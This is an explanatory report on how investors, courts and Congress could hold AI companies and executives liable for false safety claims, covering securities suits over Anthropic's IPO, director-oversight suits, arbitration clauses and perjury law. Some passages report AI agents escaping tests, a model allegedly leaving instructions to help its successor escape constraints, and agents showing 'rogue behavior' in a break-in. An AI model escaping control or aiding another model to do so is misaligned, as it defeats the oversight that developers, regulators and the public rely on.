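| Deadline | One year after discovering the falsehood, and at most three years after the offering | Two years after discovering the violation, and at most five years after it happened |

Section 11 lets investors sue certain outsiders as well as the company, which gives those outsiders a reason to check safety claims before the company files them. Goldman Sachs and the other banks that sold Anthropic's shares could owe investors money over a false claim about Anthropic's tests unless they had investigated with reasonable care. A bank that read the safety section of the prospectus but never spoke to the people who ran the tests would have a weak defense.

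Rule 10b-5 limits whom investors can sue over a misleading statement. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. Investors therefore usually can't sue a researcher who drafts a misleading system card, though they can sue the company that publishes it. But in *Lorenzo* (2019), the Court held that someone who knowingly passes on another person's lie can still be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme.

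Investors who cannot trace their shares to a registration statement can lose a Section 11 claim even when the statement was plainly false. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, listed in 2019 without a conventional IPO, and registered and unregistered shares went on sale the same day. Fiyyaz Pirani, an investor, could not show which kind he had bought. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 11 covers only shares issued under the registration statement the investor is challenging. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports that the Second Circuit applied that ruling in March 2026, when it upheld the dismissal of a Section 11 claim against Barclays. The claim failed because the investors had received their securities in a reverse split that the registration statement did not cover.

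Anthropic held a conventional IPO, so people who bought directly from the underwriters should have no trouble tracing their shares to it. Those who buy on the exchange will find this harder over time. Early investors and employees usually promise not to sell for some months after an IPO. Once they start selling, their shares mix with the registered ones in brokers' accounts, and a buyer can no longer tell which kind they have.

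Some of Anthropic's largest new investors may have no Section 11 claim. The company sold shares privately at the same time as the IPO, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google and Broadcom, both Anthropic suppliers, bought about $10 billion and $1 billion respectively. Section 11 does not cover shares sold privately, so those buyers would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 or their own contracts.

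The deadlines for suing can pass before a rare disaster shows that a safety claim was wrong. Investors have until about November 2029 to sue over Anthropic's prospectus under Section 11 and until about November 2031 under Rule 10b-5. If a safeguard described in the prospectus had a hidden flaw that first caused an accident in 2032, both deadlines would have passed.

### What could Anthropic's investors recover?

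Section 11 damages equal the price the investor paid, up to the offering price, minus the shares' value on the day the suit was filed. If the investor has already sold the shares, the sale price replaces that value.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If their value had fallen to $60 when investors sued, each share would support a claim of up to $23:

980 million × ($83 − $60) = $22.54 billion

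This is the maximum for claims over those shares. Anyone who sold above $83 has no loss, some later buyers will be unable to trace their shares to the registered offering, and the defendants can subtract any part of the price drop that they prove had another cause. If the banks also used their option to buy additional registered shares, the maximum would be somewhat higher.

On December 4, 2026, the shares traded at roughly $120, about 45% above the offering price. Buyers at the offering price therefore had no Section 11 loss, however misleading the prospectus might have been, and would have none unless the shares fell by more than about 31%. Rule 10b-5 is more useful to people who bought later, because the offering price does not limit their damages. The table gives the most an investor could claim per share if the price fell from $120 and stayed at the new level.

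| Shares fall to | Bought at $83, Section 11 | Bought at $83, Rule 10b-5 | Bought at $120, Section 11 | Bought at $120, Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| $60 | $23 | $23 | $23 | $60 |

The Rule 10b-5 figures hold only if exposure of the falsehood caused the whole fall in the share price, which is rarely true. If the market learned on the same day that Anthropic had exaggerated its testing and that it had lost a large customer, the investors' expert would have to separate the two effects.

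Companies usually settle for a small fraction of the maximum. According to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026), the median settlement in Rule 10b-5 cases in the first half of 2026 was 5.4% of investors' estimated losses. The same percentage of $22.5 billion would be about $1.2 billion, or roughly 1% of the $117 billion that Zinner says Anthropic expected to keep from the IPO and the private sale. The comparison is rough because very large cases tend to settle for lower percentages, while cases with claims under both laws tend to settle for more.

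The company and its insurers normally pay such settlements. Shareholders who still own the stock therefore help pay to compensate those who bought at the wrong time, while the executives who approved the false claim often pay nothing.

### The AI cases so far

Cornerstone counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 15 in 2024. Seven of the 2026 cases concerned companies developing AI products, and most of the others involved data centers or hardware. Cornerstone has no separate category for safety.

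The AI cases made up only 13% of the half-year's main filings but 73% of the losses. The companies involved lost $385 billion in market value as the alleged falsehoods came to light. That figure includes falls unrelated to the allegations, so it is a better measure of the companies' size and share volatility than of fraud.

All 15 suits included claims under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and only one added a Section 11 claim. The scarcity of Section 11 claims is unsurprising, since few large AI companies had gone public recently. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic could lead to more of them if either company's shares fall below the offering price.

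Outcome data are available only for securities class actions as a whole. Cooley reports 56 dismissals and 39 settlements in the first half of 2026, using figures from two consulting firms with different methods. The median settlement was $20 million. Dismissals took a median of 1.5 years and settlements 3.7 years. Of the 72 AI cases filed since 2020, investors filed 46 in the past two and a half years, so most are too recent for a settlement rate to mean much. The delay also weakens the deterrent, because an AI company may release several generations of models before it pays for a false claim about one.

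Three suits show how courts might handle a safety claim:

- **Apple.** In June 2025 investors sued over Apple's announcement of a much more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant. They alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it presented the features a year earlier and could not reasonably have expected to have them ready for its next phones. An AI company that announced a safeguard it had not built would invite the same complaint.
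- **GigaCloud.** This online marketplace for bulky goods said in its 2022 IPO documents that it used AI in its logistics. In January 2025 a New York judge let investors pursue claims under the Securities Act, which includes Section 11, but dismissed their Rule 10b-5 claims because they had not adequately alleged scienter.
- **Tesla.** Investors sued in 2023, alleging that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated the safety of its driver-assistance software. A California judge dismissed the case in September 2024. She treated some of the statements as plans for the future and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that the others were false or that Musk knew it.

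The Tesla suit is the closest to a case about AI safety, and its failure is discouraging for investors. Outsiders can study crash statistics for cars, but an investor challenging a claim about how well a lab controls its unreleased models would have less public evidence to put in the complaint. GigaCloud's case suggests that investors have a better chance with a false statement in an IPO prospectus than with the same statement in a blog post.

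Few shareholder suits reach a jury, but three did in the first half of 2026, and investors won one of them. According to Cornerstone, a California jury found Musk liable in March for false or misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. He made the statements outside SEC filings while he was trying to buy the company. AI executives who post freely about safety run a similar risk if investors trade on what they write.

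*Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a ruling that let Anthropic subscribers pursue key claims over advertising that promised "5x or 20x more usage." The subscribers did not have to own shares to sue, but their complaint is about how much service they received, not about safety.

### Suing directors for failed oversight

In a derivative suit, a shareholder claims that directors breached their duties to the company, and any money recovered goes to the company. The suit does not require a false statement or a fall in the share price. Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed most of the relevant law.

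The main claim is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough. Delaware judges have called this one of the hardest claims in corporate law to win. It became somewhat easier in 2019, when the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court considered food safety essential to Blue Bell's business, but the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing it.

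In September 2021 a Delaware judge applied that reasoning to Boeing's board after the two 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss the subject regularly. The judge also cited allegations that the board had publicly misdescribed how it monitored the plane. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Investors could not have obtained those changes through a damages claim under Section 11.

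Shareholders would find it hard to argue that Anthropic's board had no oversight system, because the company has published detailed policies for testing its models and reporting the results. They would instead need evidence that directors received a serious warning and knowingly did nothing. A claim might succeed if researchers told the board in writing that a model was too dangerous to use inside the company, and the board neither discussed the warning nor asked for more information. The claim would probably fail if the board discussed the warning and decided to proceed.

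The law also distinguishes between breaking rules and taking risks. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over its subprime mortgage losses, because directors are not liable merely for misjudging a business risk. Facebook's shareholders alleged that its directors had let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The defendants settled during the trial in July 2025 for an amount later reported as $190 million. An AI company's board would therefore be more exposed to liability if it knowingly let the company break a safety law than if it accepted a grave but lawful risk.

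Before suing, a shareholder must either ask the board to bring the case itself or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. Futility could be difficult to show at Anthropic because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, elects most of the board. This arrangement is meant to keep directors focused on the company's mission, but it also makes them look more impartial when a shareholder wants to sue.

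### Getting the company's records

Shareholders who suspect a failure of oversight can demand company records before they sue. In the Boeing case, shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages this way, which allowed them to describe what the board had and had not discussed.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A shareholder can still obtain formal records, such as board minutes and materials given to directors, but must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought with "reasonable particularity." A company that has kept proper formal records generally does not have to provide emails or staff messages. To get anything more, the shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential.

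The remaining right could still be useful in a dispute over AI safety. Board papers would show whether Anthropic's directors had heard about the staff doubts that Axios reported in November. But they would not show what engineers had told one another or what managers had removed from a presentation before it reached the board, and investors often need those facts to prove that a public statement was knowingly false.

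### Enforcing the public benefit duty

Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose, which Anthropic defines as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a person injured by an AI system could not do so without owning stock.

Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue over a listed public benefit corporation must together hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the size of the stake held by Anthropic's charitable fund, which suggests that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. At $120 a share, a 2% stake would cost about $40 billion, but the $2 million threshold requires only about 16,700 shares, which a small foundation or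 a group of wealthy people worried about AI could afford.

Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the safety reports, debated them and released the model anyway would very likely meet this test, though there is almost no case law applying it.

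Shareholders could also invoke the duty to complain that a company was too cautious. For example, a shareholder who thought Anthropic's six-week training delay cost too much could argue that the board gave investors' financial interests too little weight. That suit would probably fail for the same reason.

### The founders' votes and the trust

Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to replace directors. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

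| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
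| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

The founders' share has no economic value, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Anthropic warns in its filing that, until then, holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* highlights a similar warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

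The trust is the main internal check on the founders. Its four trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research group. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would act as a check on safety in particular. He describes it as a body for good corporate governance and notes that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

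Investors can sue over a false prospectus under Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 regardless of their voting rights. At most companies, evidence that emerges in court can also persuade shareholders to vote directors out, but Anthropic's public shareholders could still lose every contested vote while the founders remain united.

### Forcing shareholders into arbitration

A company may be able to keep shareholders' securities claims out of court by requiring private arbitration in its charter or bylaws. For decades the SEC effectively stopped companies with such clauses from going public by refusing to accelerate the date on which their registration statements took effect, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) explains. In September 2025 the SEC announced that these clauses would no longer affect its decisions about acceleration. The new policy does not settle whether the clauses are enforceable,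 as Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) points out.

SpaceX is the only frontier AI company known to have adopted an arbitration clause. In October 2026, Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* reported that more than 330 companies had gone public since the change and only SpaceX had included one. The article appeared five days before Anthropic published its S-1. Coverage of that filing has focused on Anthropic's share classes and has not reported an arbitration clause. Alphabet and Meta have no known arbitration clauses either.

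SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court. Disputes that this court cannot hear go to arbitration. These include Rule 10b-5 claims, because federal law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over them. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX's lawyers designed the bylaws to produce this result. Section 11 claims from the IPO can stay in the Business Court, because state courts may hear them.

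The ban on class actions may matter more than the choice of forum. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) says the ban appears to apply in every forum, including court. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury. According to Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes*, they must meet the strict federal standard for alleging fraud even in state court and arbitration.

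Someone who bought 100 shares and lost $23 on each has a claim for $2,300. Proving that a safety statement was false could require experts on AI testing and share prices, who would charge far more than that. In a class action, thousands of investors share the cost. A pension fund with a $50 million loss could still afford to arbitrate alone, but it might get no public ruling or public record of the evidence, because arbitration is usually private.

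Investors received $3.7 billion from class-action settlements in 2024 and $345 million through SEC enforcement, according to Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton represents investors in class actions and has an interest in keeping them. Supporters of arbitration argue that many class actions are wasteful and benefit lawyers more than shareholders. But SEC enforcement is shrinking, so companies that escape class actions have less reason to fear any securities case.

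SpaceX has also restricted derivative suits. Texas lets companies require a minimum stake to bring them, and SpaceX chose 3%. For every $1 trillion the company is worth, a group of shareholders would need $30 billion of stock to sue its directors for ignoring a safety problem at xAI.

Opponents have a serious argument that the arbitration clause is void, because both of the main federal securities statutes forbid contracts that waive investors' rights under them. But the Supreme Court has enforced arbitration agreements between brokers and their customers since the 1980s, holding that arbitration changes only where a claim is heard. SpaceX's shareholders signed no such agreement, so a court would have to decide whether buying a share counts as agreeing to the company's bylaws. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect a challenge and warn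 that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations if many shareholders filed at once.

Delaware companies currently have less freedom, though how much less is disputed. The state's supreme court ruled in 2020 that a company may require shareholders to bring Section 11 claims in federal court, as The D&O Diary's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) recounts. Shareholders bound by such a requirement can still go to court. A newer Delaware statute lets companies choose the forum for other claims related to their business, as long as shareholders can sue in at least one court in the state. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues that this statute does not prohibit arbitration of federal securities claims, since it never mentions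 arbitration.

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, law professors at New York University, are more doubtful. In an abstract published in the Legal Theory Blog post *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026), they write that arbitration clauses covering shareholders' direct claims are "either invalid or of uncertain validity" under current law. Their reading fits the requirement of a Delaware court better. But they expect some states to change their laws to attract companies, and they think Delaware should permit arbitration too, if the clause is in the charter and not just the bylaws.

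That condition is meant to protect shareholders, because a board can often change bylaws alone but needs a shareholder vote to amend the charter. It would give Anthropic's public shareholders very little protection, because the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote. Unless the charter requires a larger majority or a separate vote of Class A holders, the founders could approve an arbitration clause even if everyone who bought stock in the IPO objected.

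## What does an executive risk by misleading Congress?

An executive who lies to Congress can face up to five years in prison. SpaceX can limit how its shareholders sue, but no bylaw can stop prosecutors from bringing criminal charges. They rarely do, and the opinions and forecasts that executives usually offer about AI risk would be especially hard to prosecute.

### Three federal crimes

The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018) describes three crimes an executive could commit by misleading Congress. Perjury requires an oath, but making false statements to the government does not. Obstruction of Congress means impeding a congressional inquiry for an improper purpose, for example by misleading a committee or hiding documents from it.

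| | Perjury (Section 1621) | False statements (Section 1001) | Obstruction of Congress (Section 1505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath needed? | Yes | No | No |
| State of mind | Did not believe the statement | Knew it was false, or deliberately avoided finding out | Acted with an improper purpose |
| Is one witness's word enough to prove falsity? | No, prosecutors need a second witness or other corroboration | Yes, if the jury believes it | Yes, if the jury believes it |
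| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

(The false-statements maximum is higher in terrorism and some sex-crime cases.)

Section 1001 covers much of the unsworn testimony that perjury law does not. In Congress, it applies only to administrative matters, such as procurement, and to investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or another official body. A chief executive could face charges for misleading a committee's investigators in an unsworn interview, but probably not for saying the same thing in a private conversation with a single senator.

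The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have also convicted corporations of false statements under Section 1001, but rarely if ever of perjury. Correcting a lie later is no defense to either crime, although a quick correction may help show that the witness simply made a mistake.

These laws suit safety claims better than securities law does in one respect. A false statement is material if it could influence the committee's decisions, even if nobody on the committee believed it. Legislators deciding whether to regulate AI agents would clearly care about an escape, even if it cost the company nothing.

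### Answers that are true but misleading

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath in his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but it implied that he had never had a personal Swiss account, when he had held one for about five years.

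The Supreme Court threw out Samuel Bronston's perjury conviction in 1973. Chief Justice Burger wrote for a unanimous Court that the perjury statute does not reach a literally true answer, even if the witness means to mislead. The questioner is responsible for noticing the evasion and asking again. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, a guide for prosecutors, explains that the jury must consider whether the witness believed the answer was true, not whether the witness intended to divert the questioning.

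Evasive answers are easier to expose in a courtroom than in a congressional hearing. A trial lawyer can spend a day on one subject with the documents at hand. Members of Congress usually get about five minutes each, and often use part of that time to make a speech. Suppose an AI company's agent escaped from a test last month. A senator asks an executive, "Have your agents ever escaped from a test?" and the executive answers, "We run our dangerous tests in isolated environments." If the company does so now, the answer is true, and the senator may never learn about the escape.

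*Bronston* does not protect every evasive witness. Courts have refused to excuse a false answer just because the question was slightly ambiguous. The obstruction law also expressly covers "misleading" statements, so prosecutors can argue that it reaches some answers that perjury law does not. That argument has limits. A jury convicted the baseball player Barry Bonds of obstruction under a related law for a rambling answer to a grand jury, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction in 2015 because the answer was not material.

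### Why opinions and forecasts rarely qualify

Stating an opinion under oath can be perjury, but only if the witness does not hold that opinion. In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest US tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee, and Representative Ron Wyden asked each whether nicotine was addictive. Most replied that they believed it was not. The head of R.J. Reynolds said that cigarettes did not meet the "classic definitions" of addiction.

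The evidence against that view was strong. The US surgeon general had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, and a lawyer at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, had written the same in an internal memo in 1963. But to convict an executive, prosecutors would have had to prove what he himself believed on the day he testified, 31 years after that memo. The Justice Department investigated for about five years and ended its criminal inquiry in 1999 without charging any of the seven.

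That year it sued the companies under a civil racketeering law instead. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades, including about addiction. The government could draw on half a century of the companies' records and public statements, so the civil case did not depend on what the seven executives had believed when they testified in 1994.

A case over an opinion on AI would be even harder. The scientific evidence on nicotine was well established by 1994, but researchers disagree about whether developers will be able to control much more capable models. An executive who swears that the company's next model will be safe has probably committed no crime unless private messages show that the executive thought otherwise. Terms such as "aligned" and "under control" also allow an executive to give the R.J. Reynolds answer, that the problem does not meet some definition.

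An executive risks even less by making a forecast. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. If that had not become possible by 2026, his forecast would have been wrong, but it would have been a lie only if he hadn't believed it when he gave it.

The risky answers are those about past events, because emails and logs can contradict them. For example, an executive might say that the company tested a model before staff used it, that no employee objected to its release, or that nobody reported an escape to management before a certain date.

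### From the hearing to a verdict

The majority party in each chamber chairs the committees, and the chairs decide whom to call. Members of the minority can write letters and issue invitations, but executives are free to decline. In June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined a request from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, to appear at a hearing on AI. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026) records her complaint that Americans deserved answers "in a public forum." In November the committee itself asked him to appear or face a subpoena (Pringle, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*, 2026), and he appeared.

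Committees issue subpoenas by a vote or through the chair, depending on their rules. Defying one is a separate crime, contempt of Congress, punishable by up to a year in jail. If the witness appears, a member may administer an oath, but many committees don't. Perjury requires both an oath and a properly constituted hearing. In 1949 the Supreme Court overturned a union leader's perjury conviction because prosecutors had not shown that enough members were in the room when he testified. Most committees have since set very low quorums for taking testimony.

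If members of Congress think a witness lied, they can send the Justice Department a criminal referral. The department can ignore the referral, or bring a case without one. Prosecutors need a grand jury to indict the witness, generally within five years of the testimony, and a trial jury to convict. The president can pardon the witness at any stage.

In February 2008, the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens denied to a House committee that he had used steroids. Two weeks later, the committee's chairman and its senior Republican asked the Justice Department to investigate, and a grand jury indicted him in 2010. His first trial ended in a mistrial in 2011 after prosecutors showed the jury evidence that the judge had excluded. In June 2012, more than four years after the hearing, a second jury acquitted him of perjury, false statements and obstruction. The defense had attacked the main witness against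 him, his former trainer, as a liar.

### How often does anyone go to prison?

"Only six people" were convicted of perjury or related charges in connection with Congress in the 60 years before 2007, according to the standard count by P.J. Meitl, a former congressional aide and federal prosecutor. The Federalist quotes the figure from his 2007 law review article, which the legal commentary site Verdict identifies as "The Perjury Paradox." Verdict observed in 2013 that little had changed.

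Meitl blamed demanding statutes, strong defenses and "a lack of political will to enforce the law," in a passage quoted by Hot Air (2016), a conservative blog. He added that witnesses and their lawyers increasingly knew how rare prosecutions were. An executive's lawyer who looks up the odds of prosecution will find them reassuring. But the low count does not prove that witnesses lie freely, because some must be telling the truth and others say "I don't recall."

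Prosecutors have been somewhat more active since Meitl's article, mostly in political cases.

| Witness | Subject and year of the statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tobacco executives | Whether nicotine is addictive, 1994 | No charges |
| Miguel Tejada, baseball player | Steroids in baseball, 2005 | Pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor; a year's probation |
| Roger Clemens, baseball player | His own steroid use, 2008 | Mistrial, then acquittal |
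| James Clapper, director of national intelligence | Surveillance of Americans, 2013 | No charges |
| Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's lawyer | A property project in Moscow, 2017 | Pleaded guilty; two months, served alongside a longer sentence for other crimes |
| Roger Stone, Trump adviser | Contacts about WikiLeaks, 2017 | Convicted at trial; 40 months, which Trump commuted before pardoning him |
| James Comey, former FBI director | Leaks to the press, 2020 | Indicted in 2025; a judge dismissed the case two months later |

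The prosecutions of Cohen and Stone succeeded because each man had made precise claims that records disproved. Cohen wrote to two committees that the Moscow project had ended in January 2016, but he had kept working on it for months after that. Stone denied writing messages that investigators later found. Cohen pleaded guilty to making false statements, and a jury convicted Stone of false statements, obstruction and witness tampering. Neither was convicted of perjury. An AI executive who falsely denied receiving a safety report would take a similar risk.

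The later history of the Stone and Comey cases shows how much depends on the president. Stone never served his sentence. Prosecutors charged Comey days after Trump had publicly demanded action against him, and less than a week before the five-year limit expired. The judge dismissed the indictment because the prosecutor who obtained it had been appointed unlawfully, without ruling on whether Comey had lied. *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress* (Lucas, 2021) also describes prosecutors as selective. An AI executive's legal risk may therefore depend as much on relations with the White House as on how honest and careful the testimony was.

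### Altman's testimony in 2023

OpenAI's Sam Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator John Kennedy suggested that Altman must make a lot of money. According to the hearing transcript, Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said on its website later in 2023 that he held no equity directly, and that his only interest came through a fund run by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to lead. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI. In a December 2024 interview, Altman said he had also once held a small indirect stake through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and had sold it. He did not say whether he still held the Sequoia stake when he testified.

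A separate complaint concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. Altman legally owned it until 2024. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner, the former director, said he had not told the board that he owned it, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman's critics can argue that his answer left senators with a false impression. Kennedy was asking about money, and a person who would gain if OpenAI's value rose had a stake, however small, in how Congress regulated it. Someone trying to be open could have mentioned the Y Combinator fund in one more sentence.

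Altman's defenders have the better legal argument. An investor in a fund does not usually own the shares the fund holds, so "no equity" was probably true in the ordinary legal sense. His answer was very close to Bronston's about his company's account, but less evasive, because Altman had no reason to think Kennedy was asking about old investment funds. Prosecutors would also have to show that he knew the answer was false, and that an interest he later called insignificant could have influenced the subcommittee. No prosecutor is known to have charged him over it, and the deadline to do so is in May 2028.

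Altman's statements about safety drew less scrutiny. Some were opinions, such as his warning that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong." He also testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it, and that the company was not yet training the model that would become GPT-5. Project records could confirm or refute both of these factual claims.

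Altman also said that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without approval from the joint board meant to review its safety. Microsoft eventually confirmed this. Altman could answer that the trial was Microsoft's and that OpenAI had not yet released the model. A prosecutor would have to rebut that reading of "release" before addressing what Altman knew.

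One exchange that day shows how easily a witness can leave a question unanswered. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and no senator pressed him. He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Without Marcus's remark, Altman's first answer would have stood, and it would have been lawful under *Bronston*.

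Other heads of frontier AI companies have testified under oath since then. Amodei testified two months later, at the hearing where he gave his forecast about biological attacks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg testified in January 2024, but about children's safety on social media.

### The attempts of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in gave Congress a specific event to ask about. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and other House Democrats sent three letters. One asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would "answer questions under oath." The Democrats wanted to know what had caused the recent security incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat.

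The other two letters went to OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Stanciuc (2026) considers them the sharper ones. One question to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. That question has a factual answer, so it is better suited to a false-statement case than anything about existential risk.

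But the Democrats were in the minority, and Stanciuc points out that they could not convene a hearing or subpoena anyone. Johnson, who could have pressed for a hearing, had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. A false reply to the letters might not even have violated Section 1001, because a group of members writing on their own behalf is not a committee investigation.

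An inquiry that began in September has more legal force. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman that the subcommittee was investigating OpenAI's handling of the break-in. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes his charge that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. The letter lists what he says the company knew in May, late June and early July.

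If OpenAI answers that letter falsely, it is misleading an investigation under a subcommittee's authority. Both the company and the person who wrote the answer could face charges, even if nobody takes an oath. Hawley's dates also make evasion harder, because the company has to accept or dispute each one. But his control of the subcommittee ends in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate, and the next chair will decide whether to continue the investigation.

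As of early December 2026, no chief executive of a frontier AI company was known to have testified to Congress under oath about the break-in, or about AI safety since it happened.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

The closest test of these laws came on December 3, 2026, when Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier AI companies use but is not a frontier AI company itself, and the hearing was about illegal chip exports to China rather than the safety of AI models.

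The dispute had been building all year. In March Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican on the committee, asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether Jensen Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled the officials who grant export licenses (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). A letter to Nvidia on the Senate Banking Committee's website lists alleged diversions, including servers worth $510 million. In the autumn Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese agent.

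Two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. According to a committee summary, the two men appeared to contradict each other on several points (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). That alone would not be enough to convict either of them. Prosecutors can sometimes charge a witness who swears to two incompatible stories in court without proving which is false. But that rule does not cover testimony to Congress, and here the stories came from different people.

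The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the public hearing by telling Huang to "think carefully before you answer" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also demanded that Nvidia preserve its documents, so destroying any to hinder the inquiry could be obstruction. Warren said in her opening statement that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to his investors.

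Huang made one large concession, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026): "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

Warren's case rests on Huang's earlier statements. Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026), which draws on her office's account and reports by The Hill, CNBC and TechCrunch, lists them. In May 2025 he told reporters there was "no evidence of any chip diversion." That November he said he had "chased down every single concern." About two months before the hearing, he again said there was no evidence of smuggling.

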